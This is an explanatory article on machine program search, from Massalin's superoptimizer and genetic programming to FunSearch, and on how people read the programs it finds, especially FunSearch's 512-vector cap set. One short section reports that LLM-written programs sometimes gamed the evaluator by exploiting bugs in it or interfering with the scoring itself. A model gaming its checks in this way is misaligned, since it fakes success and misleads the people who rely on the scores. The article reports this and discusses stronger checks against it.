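# Programs found by machine search that people could read and learn from: FunSearch, AlphaDev and later cases

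## What program search produces and what reading it can give

Program search is a way of solving problems in which a computer proposes many small programs, runs each one to get a score, and bases its next proposals on the best of them. The result is a program that people can read, sometimes only a few lines long. Since 2023, mathematicians and engineers have several times read such a program, learned something new from it, and used what they learned.

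Most computer searches return an answer without a program that generates it. The cap set problem, a well-known open question in combinatorics, shows the difference. A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three distinct vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The aim is to make the set as large as possible. In 2023 FunSearch, a program search from Google DeepMind, found a cap set of 512 vectors with eight entries each. Written out, that answer is 4,096 digits. It is easy to check because any two vectors determine the third that would complete a forbidden triple. A computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third vector is never in the set. This proves that the list is a cap set, but it doesn't explain why the list works or how to build a large cap set in nine dimensions.

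FunSearch returned a short program that generates the list. The evaluator is the fixed code that runs a candidate program and returns its score. People write it before the search starts, and the search cannot change it. For cap sets, the score is the number of vectors. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues point out in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) that many mathematical problems are like this one, easy to evaluate and hard to solve.

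### Short descriptions of long lists

A smaller cap set shows what a program adds to a list. Take every vector of length eight whose entries are only 0 and 1. There are 256 of them, starting 00000000, 00000001, 00000010, and the full list runs to 2,048 digits. One line of Python prints it, using a standard function that forms every combination:

`print(list(product([0, 1], repeat=8)))`

Anyone who reads this line can also see why the set is a cap set. Three numbers that are each 0 or 1 add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all equal, so three vectors from the set can sum to zero modulo 3 only if they are identical. Changing the 8 to a 9 makes the line print 512 vectors in nine dimensions, and the same proof applies. The list also contains all of this, in a sense, but a reader would have to guess the rule first.

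The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that produces it. It is tiny for the regular list above. A list of 2,048 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far too few short programs to produce all the possible lists. A short program for a long list is therefore evidence of a pattern. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this link between short programs and patterns is central to how FunSearch handles large problems. One of their results is an admissible set, a set of more than 200,000 vectors that specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones, and a few lines of code generate it. They rightly make the link to Kolmogorov complexity only "in a loose sense", because no method can compute that quantity in general. A program found by search gives only an upper bound on the length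 of the shortest one, and even a short program can be unclear.

Some programs found by search are heuristics, decision rules that usually work well but don't guarantee the best result. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) studies such rules for factories where new jobs keep arriving and must be assigned to machines and put in order. Because future jobs aren't known yet, the search can't produce a fixed schedule, so its result is the rule itself.

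Program searches also differ in where their candidates come from. FunSearch gives a large language model (LLM) programs that scored well and has it write another. An LLM is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text and code to continue the text it receives. AlphaDev, another Google DeepMind system, uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug to the sink and loses some for breaking it. In AlphaDev, each action adds one assembly instruction, an elementary processor operation such as copying a value or comparing two.

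### Massalin's superoptimizer

People were reading machine-found programs before either of these systems existed. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a tool that takes a small machine-code function and looks for the shortest sequence of instructions that computes the same thing. The tool searches by brute force, generating every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. It skips sequences that a shorter one could replace, and stops at the first match.

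The hard part was checking whether a candidate program did the same thing as the original. An early version of Massalin's search translated programs into Boolean formulas and compared those. This proved that two programs were equivalent, but it checked only about 40 candidates a second, which was fast enough for programs of three instructions. Massalin then switched to running each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs. Nearly all wrong programs failed immediately, and the rate rose to 50,000 a second. Passing these tests didn't prove a program correct, so Massalin read the remaining programs by hand. This was not difficult because each had only 4 to 13 instructions, and none turned out to be wrong.

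The paper's main example is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative one. A C compiler of the time turned it into nine instructions for the Motorola 68020 processor. Massalin estimated that most programmers would need eight, using comparisons and conditional jumps, and that clever ones could manage with six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no jumps.

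In the routine, d0 and d1 are registers, slots in the processor that each hold a 32-bit number. The input x starts in d0 and the result ends up in d1, which can hold any value at the start. The carry flag is an extra bit that an addition sets to 1 when the result is too large for the register, and that a subtraction sets to 1 when it has to borrow. Negative numbers have a 1 as their top bit.

| Instruction | Effect | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
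|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | doubles d0; the old top bit becomes the carry | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | puts d1 − d1 − carry in d1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 |
| `negx.l d0` | puts 0 − d0 − carry in d0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 9, carry 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | puts d1 + d1 + carry in d1 | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |

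The second instruction subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1. The old value of d1 cancels out, leaving −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise. The third instruction is there only to set the carry, which it does for every input except zero; nothing uses the value it leaves in d0. Without that carry, the last instruction would give the same result for 5 and 0.

Massalin thought the programs mattered less than what they showed about how arithmetic and logical instructions fit together. The same short sequences recurred across programs. The sign routine begins by doubling a number and then subtracting a register from itself, and the routine for absolute value uses the same two instructions. They produce a mask, a register whose bits are all 1 or all 0, depending on the number's sign. The routine for the smaller of two numbers X and Y makes a similar mask. It computes X − Y, uses the mask to replace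 that difference with 0 unless X is smaller, and then adds Y, which gives the smaller number. A programmer who knows these idioms can write many other functions without jumps, which were slow on some processors. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such idioms.

A program found by search is "shortest" only among programs that use the instructions the search includes. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, noticed that Massalin's seven-instruction program for multiplying by 625 was not the shortest. The processor has an address-calculation instruction that can also multiply by 5. Since 625 is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, a program can multiply by 625 in six instructions, using four of these and two copies.

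### Genetic programming

Exhaustive search soon becomes too slow as programs get longer. Granlund and Kenner put the number of choices at each step between 100 and 1,000, so each added instruction multiplies the work by about that much. Massalin's tool took several hours to reach 12 instructions.

Genetic programming, the second ancestor of the recent systems, samples programs instead of trying them all. In *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) explain that the computer first makes a population of random programs, usually written as nested expressions, and runs each one to see how well it does. It then breeds new programs from the better ones, either by changing a piece at random (mutation) or by swapping pieces between two parents (crossover), and repeats the process. Success isn't guaranteed, but they estimate that by 2008 the method had produced at least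 60 results that could compete with human work. One was a sorting network, a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps, that sorts any seven items in 16 steps.

A 16-step network is easy to follow, but many evolved programs are not, mainly because of bloat. Poli and colleagues define bloat as growth in program size without a significant gain in score. Some of the extra code is inactive, meaning that it never runs or that the program discards its result. Researchers have proposed several explanations for bloat but have not settled on one. A simple one is that, above a certain size, there are many more long programs than short ones with any given score, so a random process with no penalty on length drifts towards the long ones.

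Even a compact result can be awkward to read. Grammatical evolution, a relative of genetic programming, once returned this formula in a search for an expression equal to cos 2x:

sin(x + x + 1/sin(sin(sin(sin(1)))))

The four nested sines are there only to help build a constant. The search had to make its constants from the number 1, and the expression containing the sines comes to about 1.59, close to π/2 (about 1.57). Replacing that expression with π/2 gives sin(2x + π/2), which equals cos 2x exactly. A reader who works this out learns the identity and also that the evolved formula only approximates it.

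The most common remedy for bloat subtracts a penalty from each program's score in proportion to its length. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) recommends studying only the smaller part of an evolved program that affects its behaviour. Xu and colleagues still find evolved scheduling rules too large and deeply nested for people to follow, so they have an LLM explain the rules in ordinary language. That may well help, but someone still has to check the explanation against the rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that having an LLM write the candidate programs also helps because, unlike random mutation, an LLM has learned from code that people wrote and tends to produce code with similar traits.

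### What reading can give

Reading a program can at least confirm that it is correct, but how useful this is depends on the evaluator. For a cap set, checking all pairs is conclusive, so reading adds nothing. Reading adds much more for the sign function, because a 32-bit register can hold about 4.3 billion different inputs and Massalin's tests covered only the whole numbers from −1024 to 1024. One input outside that range looks as if it might fail. The lowest number the register can hold, −2,147,483,648, has a 1 only in its top bit, so doubling it leaves 0 in d0, just as an input of zero does. But the third instruction also subtracts the carry, which is now 1, so it has to borrow. The carry therefore stays at 1, and the routine correctly returns −1. Reading can confirm less about a heuristic. It may show that the rule never makes an illegal choice, but not that its choices are the best ones.

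A restatement goes further by giving a simpler description of what the program does, which people write and then check against the program. Massalin gives one for a routine that converts two-digit decimal numbers to binary. Some machines store each decimal digit in its own group of four bits, so 47 is stored as 4 × 16 + 7, or 71. The superoptimizer's routine isolates the upper digit's part (64), divides it by 8, and subtracts the result three times: 71 − 8 − 8 − 8 = 47. None of its six instructions multiplies by ten, but when Massalin wrote the upper digit as H and the lower as L, the steps became 16H + L − 6H, which is 10H + L. This covers every two-digit number and explains why the routine divides by 8 and subtracts three times. People need to check a restatement because it can be simpler than the program but wrong, as "this is cos 2x" would be for the evolved formula.

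The most valuable outcome is reuse, where someone applies a fact learned from reading a found program to get a further result. Granlund and Kenner wrote a superoptimizer and used it to look for jump-free ways of comparing two numbers on IBM's RS/6000 processor. It found sequences of at most three instructions for all 16 comparisons they wanted, although some of the processor's architects had led them to expect that many of these did not exist. When they read the sequences, they noticed that almost every comparison had a version ending in an addition or subtraction. They thought this last instruction might also be able to add in another number without lengthening the code, so they changed the search to find out. Adding the extra number lengthened the code in only two of the 16 cases and shortened it in two others. They then added a rule to GCC, a widely used C compiler, that let it turn "if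 b is at most c, add one to a", for unsigned b and c, into one subtraction and one addition, with no jump.

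## How FunSearch writes, scores and selects programs

In each round, FunSearch shows the LLM two programs that have scored well, runs the new program the LLM writes, and stores it with its score for later rounds. A typical experiment produces about a million programs.

### The skeleton

Besides the evaluator, people usually write a skeleton, the part of the program that the search cannot change, with a gap for the search to fill. For cap sets in eight dimensions, the gap is the priority function, which computes a number, the priority, for each of the 6,561 possible vectors. The skeleton uses these priorities to build the set greedily. It adds the vector with the highest priority, crosses out every vector that would now complete a forbidden triple, and repeats these steps until no vectors remain.

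The search starts from a priority function that gives every vector a 0. The skeleton breaks ties by taking vectors in numerical order, so with two entries per vector it adds 00 and 01, crosses out 02, and then adds 10 and 11, which rules out everything else. In any dimension, a vector that contains a 2 forms a forbidden triple with the two vectors made by changing all its 2s to 0s or all of them to 1s. Those two come earlier in the order and are already in the set, so the skeleton can't add the original. In eight dimensions the starting program therefore builds the 256 vectors made only of 0s and 1s, and the search has to find a priority function that builds a larger set.

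Omar Fawzi (2026) says in his slides, *FunSearch*, that the choice of skeleton was crucial because the LLM doesn't have to write the routine code each time, and because the result is a valid cap set whatever numbers the priority function returns. Romera-Paredes and colleagues accept that a fixed skeleton may exclude some good programs, but found that it improved their results overall.

In the cap set skeleton, the priority function can't take into account which vectors are already in the set. The team also tried programs that could, and these did no better. The restriction probably makes each priority function easier to understand, because it is a rule about one vector at a time. But the function alone doesn't determine the final set, since the skeleton skips any vector that earlier choices have ruled out.

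FunSearch also needs a fast evaluator and a score that reflects small improvements. The cap set problem provides both, and a set with one more vector scores one point higher. Theorem proving is a poor fit because it's unclear how to give useful partial scores to failed proofs.

### The prompt

The prompt is the text that the LLM receives, and in FunSearch it is an unfinished program. It contains two earlier priority functions, with the lower-scoring one first, and the heading of a third function that has no body yet. In four dimensions it could look like this, with a second function made up for illustration:

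```python
def priority_v0(el, n):
    return 0.0

def priority_v1(el, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v0`."""
    return float((el[0]**2 + el[1]**2 - el[2]) % 3 == 0 and el[3] != 2)

def priority_v2(el, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v1`."""
```

The first function, the starting one, gives 16 vectors in four dimensions. The second puts vectors first if their third entry equals the sum of the squares of the first two, modulo 3, and their fourth entry isn't 2. These 18 vectors form a cap set that no other vector can join, though the largest cap set in four dimensions has 20. The names and comments present each function as better than the last, so an LLM that continues the pattern is likely to write something that at least looks like a further improvement.

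A real prompt for cap sets also begins with a one-line description of the task and some standard imports. It leaves out the evaluator and the rest of the skeleton, so the LLM gets little information beyond the two functions. Prompts with two functions gave better results than prompts with one, perhaps because the LLM can combine ideas from both. Adding more than two gave diminishing returns.

The team used Codey, a Google LLM trained on a large amount of code, without training it further on these problems. They chose it because it was faster than another model that would have written better programs. Codey writes four continuations for each prompt, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe Codey makes little use of what the problem is about and mainly supplies varied, grammatically correct programs that occasionally contain a good idea.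 Alexander Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that the team hadn't expected it to do so well on cap sets, because the models of the time were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the subject. It also wasn't clear beforehand that the largest known cap sets would have short descriptions.

### Scoring and storage

The evaluator runs each new program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can do. For cap sets, a program may run for 30 seconds and use 2 gigabytes of memory. FunSearch discards programs that crash, exceed these limits or return invalid results. It also discards any program that calls an earlier version, so `priority_v2` can't run `priority_v1` and adjust the answer. Readers therefore never have to trace a program through earlier versions to see what it does.

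FunSearch keeps the surviving programs in ten separate populations, or islands, which all start with the same program. Each prompt uses two programs from one randomly chosen island, and the new programs go back to that island. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs have the lowest scores. It restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

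FunSearch keeps separate populations of programs, called islands, because a population can get stuck with many similar programs that small changes no longer improve. FunSearch can abandon such a population and use the computing time for more promising ones. The islands develop independently, so a program that does well early can't take over all of them at once.

FunSearch runs in parallel, typically with 15 processes that get new programs from the LLM and about 140 that run them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that one of their larger experiments, with about two million programs, would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400 on rented computers, or at most 0.07 cents per program. The estimate is for StarCoder, a free LLM that others can run themselves, not for Codey.

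### The preference for short programs

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs into the same cluster if they have identical scores on every test input. If the inputs are cap set problems in several dimensions, for example, two programs share a cluster only if they produce sets of the same size in each dimension. To choose a program for a prompt, FunSearch picks a cluster and then a program from it.

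FunSearch picks a cluster with probability proportional to exp(score / T), where T is a temperature. Lower temperatures favour high scores more strongly. T starts at 0.1 and falls towards zero as the island fills up, then returns to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. Even at 0.1, a cluster is about 22,000 times (e to the power of 10) as likely to be picked as one scoring a point lower.

Length matters only within a cluster, where all the programs have equal scores. The chance of picking a program is proportional to the exponential of its negative length, which FunSearch first normalises and then divides by a second temperature:

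exp(−(length − shortest) / (longest × T))

Lengths are in characters, "shortest" and "longest" refer to the programs in the cluster, and this T is always 1. In a cluster of three programs with 200, 400 and 1,000 characters, their chances are about 44%, 36% and 20%. The formula printed in the paper has a sign error that would favour longer programs, but the team's released code favours shorter ones, as they intended.

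This preference for shorter programs is mild. The shortest program in a cluster is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the longest, whereas one extra point of score outweighs any difference in length. Genetic programming's length penalty, by contrast, can reject a better program for being long. FunSearch's rule targets inactive code quite well. Adding a line that has no effect leaves all of a program's scores unchanged, so the longer version joins the same cluster as the original and is less likely to be selected.

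In Google DeepMind's announcement of FunSearch, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) write that the system favours highly compact programs. The length rule alone seems too weak to justify that claim, though its effect may build up over many rounds, because an LLM that sees short examples will tend to write short functions. The skeleton also helps keep programs short by leaving routine code out of the part that evolves. But the team didn't report any runs without the length rule, so its effect is unknown.

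### Which parts mattered

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested several other parts by removing or replacing them one at a time. They ran each version five times on the problem of finding I(15,10), an admissible set of 3,003 vectors.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (every prompt contains only the starting program) | 0 of 5 |
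| No skeleton (the LLM writes code that lists all vectors in order) | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder as the LLM | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutation, no LLM | 0 of 5 |

These counts are too small to support firm conclusions. A version that succeeds 40% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 8% of the time. The average size of the largest set in each run is better evidence. The full system did best on this measure, and results were particularly poor without the skeleton or without evolution. With a single island, the search found large sets but never the full one. StarCoder also fell short of the full set, although its results beat the previous record for a related cap set problem.

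The name "no skeleton" is slightly misleading, because fixed code still went through the LLM's list and skipped any vector that broke the rules, so the final set was always valid. The test therefore shows the benefit of writing a priority function instead of code that produces the whole ordering. Removing the fixed code completely would probably have hurt the results more.

All of these tests measured only the programs' scores. The team didn't compare how long the programs from each version were or how easily people could understand them. The results support using a skeleton to find large sets, but they don't show whether it makes programs easier to read.

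The comparison with random mutation took the most work to set up. The team wrote a list of operations, such as addition, sums and square roots, and rules for inserting, deleting and changing them at random. They tried to ensure these mutations could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had left out. Even after 50 million programs, about 25 times as many as FunSearch needed, every run had stalled at least 240 vectors short of the full set. This was still better than the team had expected, and they took it as a sign of how much the skeleton and the evolution contribute.

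Later systems have kept the basic loop. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes several, including Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the open-source ShinkaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve has more elaborate rules for choosing programs and rejects new ones that are too similar to existing ones. It isn't clear how much such additions help. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first sampled programs repeatedly from the same prompt and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second gave the LLM a random selection of working programs from the previous round, regardless of their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

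This seems to conflict with FunSearch's failures without evolution. One likely reason is that the newer study used Gemini 2.5 models, which are far more capable than Codey. The problems were also different, and the comparison included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. The study suggests that evolution may matter less with stronger models, but it doesn't show that FunSearch could have done without evolution in 2023.

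Gideoni and colleagues' other main result is more consistent with the FunSearch work. On one problem, where lower values are better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. This change, which was made by people just as FunSearch's skeletons are, helped far more than the choice of search method.

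*Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) tested ways to organise the stored programs in a system similar to FunSearch. Results improved as prompts more often combined programs from different islands, up to half the time, the highest share tested. Results were much worse when programs were not grouped into clusters.

### Edited programs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues lightly edited the programs in the FunSearch paper's supplement to make them easier to read, removing unused lines, renaming some variables and adding comments. These changes don't affect what the programs do, but they make the search's output look tidier than it was. The unused lines also show that the preference for short programs hadn't removed all the inactive code.

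Some of it even survived the editing. One published priority function builds an admissible set of 43,596 vectors. It sets a variable called `coeff` to 0, never changes it, and later runs this line:

`score += (1 + w)**6 * 3 * coeff**2`

This always adds zero. A reader can safely delete it and every other use of `coeff`, but that still leaves a long sum of products with variable names like `p`, `u` and `v`. A reader can get through it in a minute but will learn little about why it produces such a large set.

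### Programs that exploited the evaluator

A high score doesn't always mean that a program has solved the problem. Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that evolved programs sometimes raised their scores by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluator. Some returned unusual outputs that the scoring code handled incorrectly, and others interfered with the scoring itself. Novikov suspects that this is a particular risk when an LLM writes code, because code has many ways to affect the system that checks it. A search over more restricted objects would offer fewer ways to exploit the evaluator.

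Novikov gives examples but doesn't say how often this happened. The evaluator is meant to protect the search from an LLM's mistakes, but it can only do so where its own code is sound. Reading the best programs is a practical second check, and it is much easier when the evolved part is only a few lines long. For cap sets, checking every pair with separate code is a stronger check, because it would reject any invalid set, even one produced by an exploit.

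## The 512-vector cap set in eight dimensions

A cap set is easiest to picture in two dimensions, where the nine vectors with two entries form a 3 × 3 grid. The forbidden triples, such as 00, 11 and 22, are the straight lines of the grid, including lines that run off one edge and return at the opposite edge. A cap set is therefore a set of points with no three on a line. FunSearch's starting program builds the cap set 00, 01, 10 and 11, which is a square in one corner of the grid. No cap set in two dimensions has more than four vectors.

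*Wiskundige ontdekkingen door Large Language Models* (Gijswijt, 2024) explains that the four-dimensional problem is about the card game SET. Each of the game's 81 cards has a colour, a shape, a number and a shading, with three options for each. Players look for three cards that are all the same or all different in each of these respects. There can be up to 20 cards on the table without such a trio, which is the size of the largest cap set in four dimensions.

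The largest cap sets in one to six dimensions have 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112 vectors, according to the entry *Maximum numbers of cards that would have no SET* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Nobody knows the maximum for seven or more dimensions. The largest known cap set in seven dimensions has 236 vectors, and mathematicians have ruled out any with 292 or more. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 vectors. The previous record, 496, came from doubling a set in projective geometry.

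Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the eight-dimensional search 140 times, and only four runs found a 512-vector cap set. In one to seven dimensions, FunSearch matched the best known sizes, according to slides from Google DeepMind.

### Choosing an order

Gijswijt notes that FunSearch's skeleton, which adds vectors in order of priority, can produce every cap set that has no room for another vector. It is enough to put that set's vectors first. The whole difficulty is therefore in finding a good order, which can be very simple. In four dimensions, Gijswijt gets the maximum of 20 from a one-line priority function:

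`(1+el[0]+el[1]+(el[2]==2)+(el[3]==2))%2`

A rule that looks sensible can also produce a small cap set. In *Greedy capsets*, Dawson, Shuvaev and Voloch (2025) started with all the vectors and repeatedly removed the one on the most remaining lines, until no lines were left. This always leaves 2ⁿ vectors in n dimensions, so it leaves 256 in eight dimensions, no more than the function FunSearch started from produces.

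### The priority function

The function that FunSearch found is about 40 lines long and mainly uses a vector's zeros and whether certain pairs of its entries are equal. Python numbers the eight positions from 0 to 7, and the function compares positions 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. If the positions are arranged in a ring, each pair is mirrored across the line through 0 and 4, which have no partners. Gijswijt's article describes the first pair as the first and last entries, which is a mistake because position 1 is the second entry.

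For eight dimensions, this shorter function gives the same priorities. Python counts a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0.

```python
def priority(v):
    a = v[1] == v[7]
    b = v[2] == v[6]
    c = v[3] == v[5]
    zeros = v.count(0)
    if zeros == 0:
        score = 72 * 1.5 ** (a + b + c)
    else:
        score = 8 * 0.5 ** (a + b)
    seen = 0
    for entry in v:
        if entry != 0:
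            score += 1
        else:
            if seen == 0:
                score *= 4
            elif seen == zeros - 1:
                score *= 0.5
            else:
                score *= 8 * 0.5 ** seen
            seen += 1
    return score * 1.5 ** (a + b)
```

A vector without zeros starts at 72, and each equal pair raises its priority, while a vector with zeros starts at 8 or less. The loop then multiplies this lower score by a total of 16 if the vector has four or five zeros, and by 8 or less otherwise. Equal pairs usually lower the priority of a vector with zeros, because the function halves the score for each of the first two pairs and later multiplies it by only 1.5.

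It is not obvious why the function halves a number and then partly undoes the halving, or why it treats the pair 3 and 5 differently from the others. The function is readable in that anyone can work out what it does to a given vector, but the code alone doesn't show which 512 vectors the skeleton will accept.

### How the team read the set

Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe in their supplement how they derived an explicit description from this function. They first looked at the list of vectors and were surprised to see a pattern. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had exactly five.

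A cap set has no inherent order. The vectors in this one were ordered only because the skeleton adds them by priority. If a search had returned the same 512 vectors in a random order, the pattern would have been hidden unless someone thought to sort them by their number of zeros.

The team then wanted to know which vectors without zeros were in the set. Each entry is 1 or 2, so there are 256 such vectors, and the set contains exactly half of them. Based on the comparisons in the code, the team counted the pairs of mirrored entries that were equal, which they called reflections. The 128 vectors in the set are exactly those with at least two reflections.

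Of the 256 vectors without zeros, 128 have equal entries in at least two of the three pairs. The two entries of any given pair are equal in half of the vectors, independently of the other pairs. All three pairs therefore have equal entries in one eighth of the vectors, or 32, and exactly two do in three eighths, or 96.

The code also explains why the dividing line falls there. These are the priorities of all the vectors without zeros:

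| Equal pairs | Vectors | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 32 | 564.75 |
| 1 and 7, 2 and 6 | 32 | 382.5 |
| 3 and 5, and one other pair | 64 | 255 |
| Only 1 and 7, or only 2 and 6 | 64 | 174 |
| Only 3 and 5 | 32 | 116 |
| None | 32 | 80 |

No vector with a zero has a priority above 192, so the skeleton reaches the 128 vectors in the first three rows before any others. It accepts them all, because vectors made only of 1s and 2s can't form a forbidden triple, just as vectors made only of 0s and 1s can't.

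The skeleton next considers the 16 vectors with nonzero entries in positions 0 to 3 and zeros elsewhere, which all have priority 192. It accepts them all, and they rule out every remaining vector without zeros. For example, 11112222 has no equal pairs. Swapping 1s and 2s in its last four positions gives 11111111, which has three equal pairs and is already in the set. These two vectors and 11110000 sum to zero modulo 3, so 11112222 can't be added. The same argument works for any vector without zeros that has at most one equal pair. The swap changes one entry in each pair, which makes equal pairs unequal and unequal pairs equal, so the resulting vector has at least two equal pairs and is already in the set.

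### The restated construction

Counting reflections also helped describe the other 384 vectors, but it wasn't enough on its own. The team found the remaining conditions by analysing the vectors themselves. They restated the construction as a short function that lists the allowed positions for nonzero entries or zeros and adds conditions on the pairs. The function checks separately whether each vector belongs to the set, so it needs no priorities or greedy construction.

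The published function lists 24 allowed choices of four positions one by one, and eight choices of three zeros. These lists have a pattern of their own, and grouping them gives five rules for the whole set:

| Positions of the nonzero entries | Condition | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | At least two of the three pairs are equal | 128 |
| 3 or 5, together with 0, 1, 2 or 0, 6, 7 or 1, 4, 6 or 2, 4, 7 | None | 8 × 16 = 128 |
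| 0 or 4, both positions of one pair (1 and 7, or 2 and 6), and one position from another pair | The entries of the complete pair differ | 16 × 8 = 128 |
| 3 and 5, and three of 1, 2, 6 and 7 | In the complete pair among those three, the entries differ | 4 × 16 = 64 |
| 0, 3, 4 and 5, and one of 1, 2, 6 and 7 | Entries 3 and 5 differ | 4 × 16 = 64 |

The code gives the rule for the vectors without zeros, and a little arithmetic shows the reason for it. For the other vectors, the idea of comparing mirrored entries came from the code, but the allowed positions came from studying the output.

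Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the first rule would have been harder to find from the vectors alone. They didn't test this, but it seems likely. A mathematician looking for a rule that selects half the vectors would probably try a parity condition first, such as an even number of 1s. Parity works for some well-known cap sets but not for this one, because "at least two out of three" is a majority condition.

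Anyone can run the restatement and check that the 512 vectors form a cap set, but its rules don't show why no forbidden triple appears.

### The resemblance to the Hill cap

The largest cap set in six dimensions, the Hill cap, has 112 vectors in two groups. The first group contains 32 of the 64 vectors without zeros. The second contains 80 vectors, each with exactly three nonzero entries. These entries can occupy ten different sets of three positions, and each set allows all eight combinations of 1s and 2s.

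The team wrote this construction as code alongside their own and found the two strikingly similar. Both sets contain half of all the vectors without zeros. Both also contain every vector whose nonzero entries fill certain positions, which make up half of the total. The second rule in the table gives these vectors for the larger set.

The first groups in six and eight dimensions are less alike than they look in the code. The team's version of the Hill cap pairs the first entry with the last, and so on inwards, and selects vectors with one or three reflections, meaning equal pairs. Gijswijt describes the same vectors as those with an even number of 1s. The two rules agree because an equal pair contains either no 1s or two, and an unequal pair contains one. If one or three of the three pairs are equal, then two or none are unequal, so the number of 1s is even. The Hill cap therefore uses a parity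 condition, unlike the majority condition in eight dimensions. The last three rules in the table also have no counterpart in six dimensions.

In 2023 the team hoped that the resemblance might lead to similar constructions in higher dimensions, but they didn't give one.

### The program for nine dimensions

FunSearch also found a priority function that builds a cap set of 1,082 vectors in nine dimensions. This equalled the record, and the team didn't publish a restatement.

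The function is much shorter than the one for eight dimensions, and each line is easy to read. It splits the vector into three groups of three entries and computes five numbers, all modulo 3. The first two are the number of nonzero entries in the whole vector and in its first six positions. The third is twice the number of nonzero entries in the first three positions. The fourth is the dot product of the first three entries and the next three. The fifth is how many of the first three entries equal the final one. The priority is a weighted sum of these five numbers.

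It is still hard to tell from this which vectors end up in the set. The 19,683 vectors share at most 51 values of the weighted sum, so on average at least 385 vectors have the same priority. Many decisions may therefore depend on how the skeleton breaks ties, which isn't part of the function. In eight dimensions, ties make no difference to the first 128 vectors, because the skeleton accepts them all, whatever their order.

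The function for eight dimensions doesn't solve the larger problem either. It accepts vectors of any length, but Gijswijt reports that it gives no good cap sets in nine to twelve dimensions. This isn't surprising, since it always compares the same three mirrored pairs. In nine dimensions, it ignores a fourth pair, positions 4 and 5.

### A later explanation, and a larger set in nine dimensions

The 512-vector set is still the largest known in eight dimensions, though nobody has proved that it is the largest possible. *Algebraic capsets* (February 2026) and Holden's *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (November 2026) both give 512 as the best lower bound.

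Holden also explained how to get the set from the Hill cap. A procedure that Holden calls a reflection lift turns the cap into a set of 512 vectors, and a reversible linear change of coordinates turns that set into FunSearch's. "Reflection" has a different meaning here, namely swapping 1s and 2s in two chosen entries, which is the same as changing the signs of those entries modulo 3.

The lift starts by splitting each vector of the Hill cap into a beginning of four entries and an ending of two. The nine possible endings are 00 and four pairs of opposites: 10 and 20, 01 and 02, 11 and 22, and 12 and 21. In suitable coordinates, swapping the 1s and 2s in the ending leaves the Hill cap unchanged, so opposite endings occur with the same beginnings. The ending 00 has 16 beginnings and each of the others has 12, which gives 16 + 8 × 12 = 112 vectors.

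Holden then replaces the two-entry endings with four-entry ones:

- The 16 beginnings that went with 00 now go with each of the eight endings that have a single nonzero entry. This gives 128 vectors.
- Each pair of opposites gets one of the four positions in the new ending. Its 12 beginnings go with each of the eight endings whose only zero is in that position. The four pairs together give 4 × 8 × 12 = 384 vectors.

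The set has 512 vectors and no forbidden triples. Three different new endings can sum to zero in only two ways. Either a single-nonzero ending combines with two endings that have their zero in the same position, such as 0100, 0111 and 0122, or the three endings have their zeros in three different positions. In both cases there are matching old endings that also sum to zero. These are 00 with a pair of opposites in the first case, and one ending from each of three pairs in the second. So if the three beginnings also summed to zero, the Hill cap would already contain a forbidden triple, which it doesn't.

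This gives the reason that the 2023 restatement lacked and shows that the resemblance to the Hill cap was more than superficial. To check it, Holden ran the published rules on all 6,561 vectors and confirmed that they select exactly the set that the lift gives after the change of coordinates.

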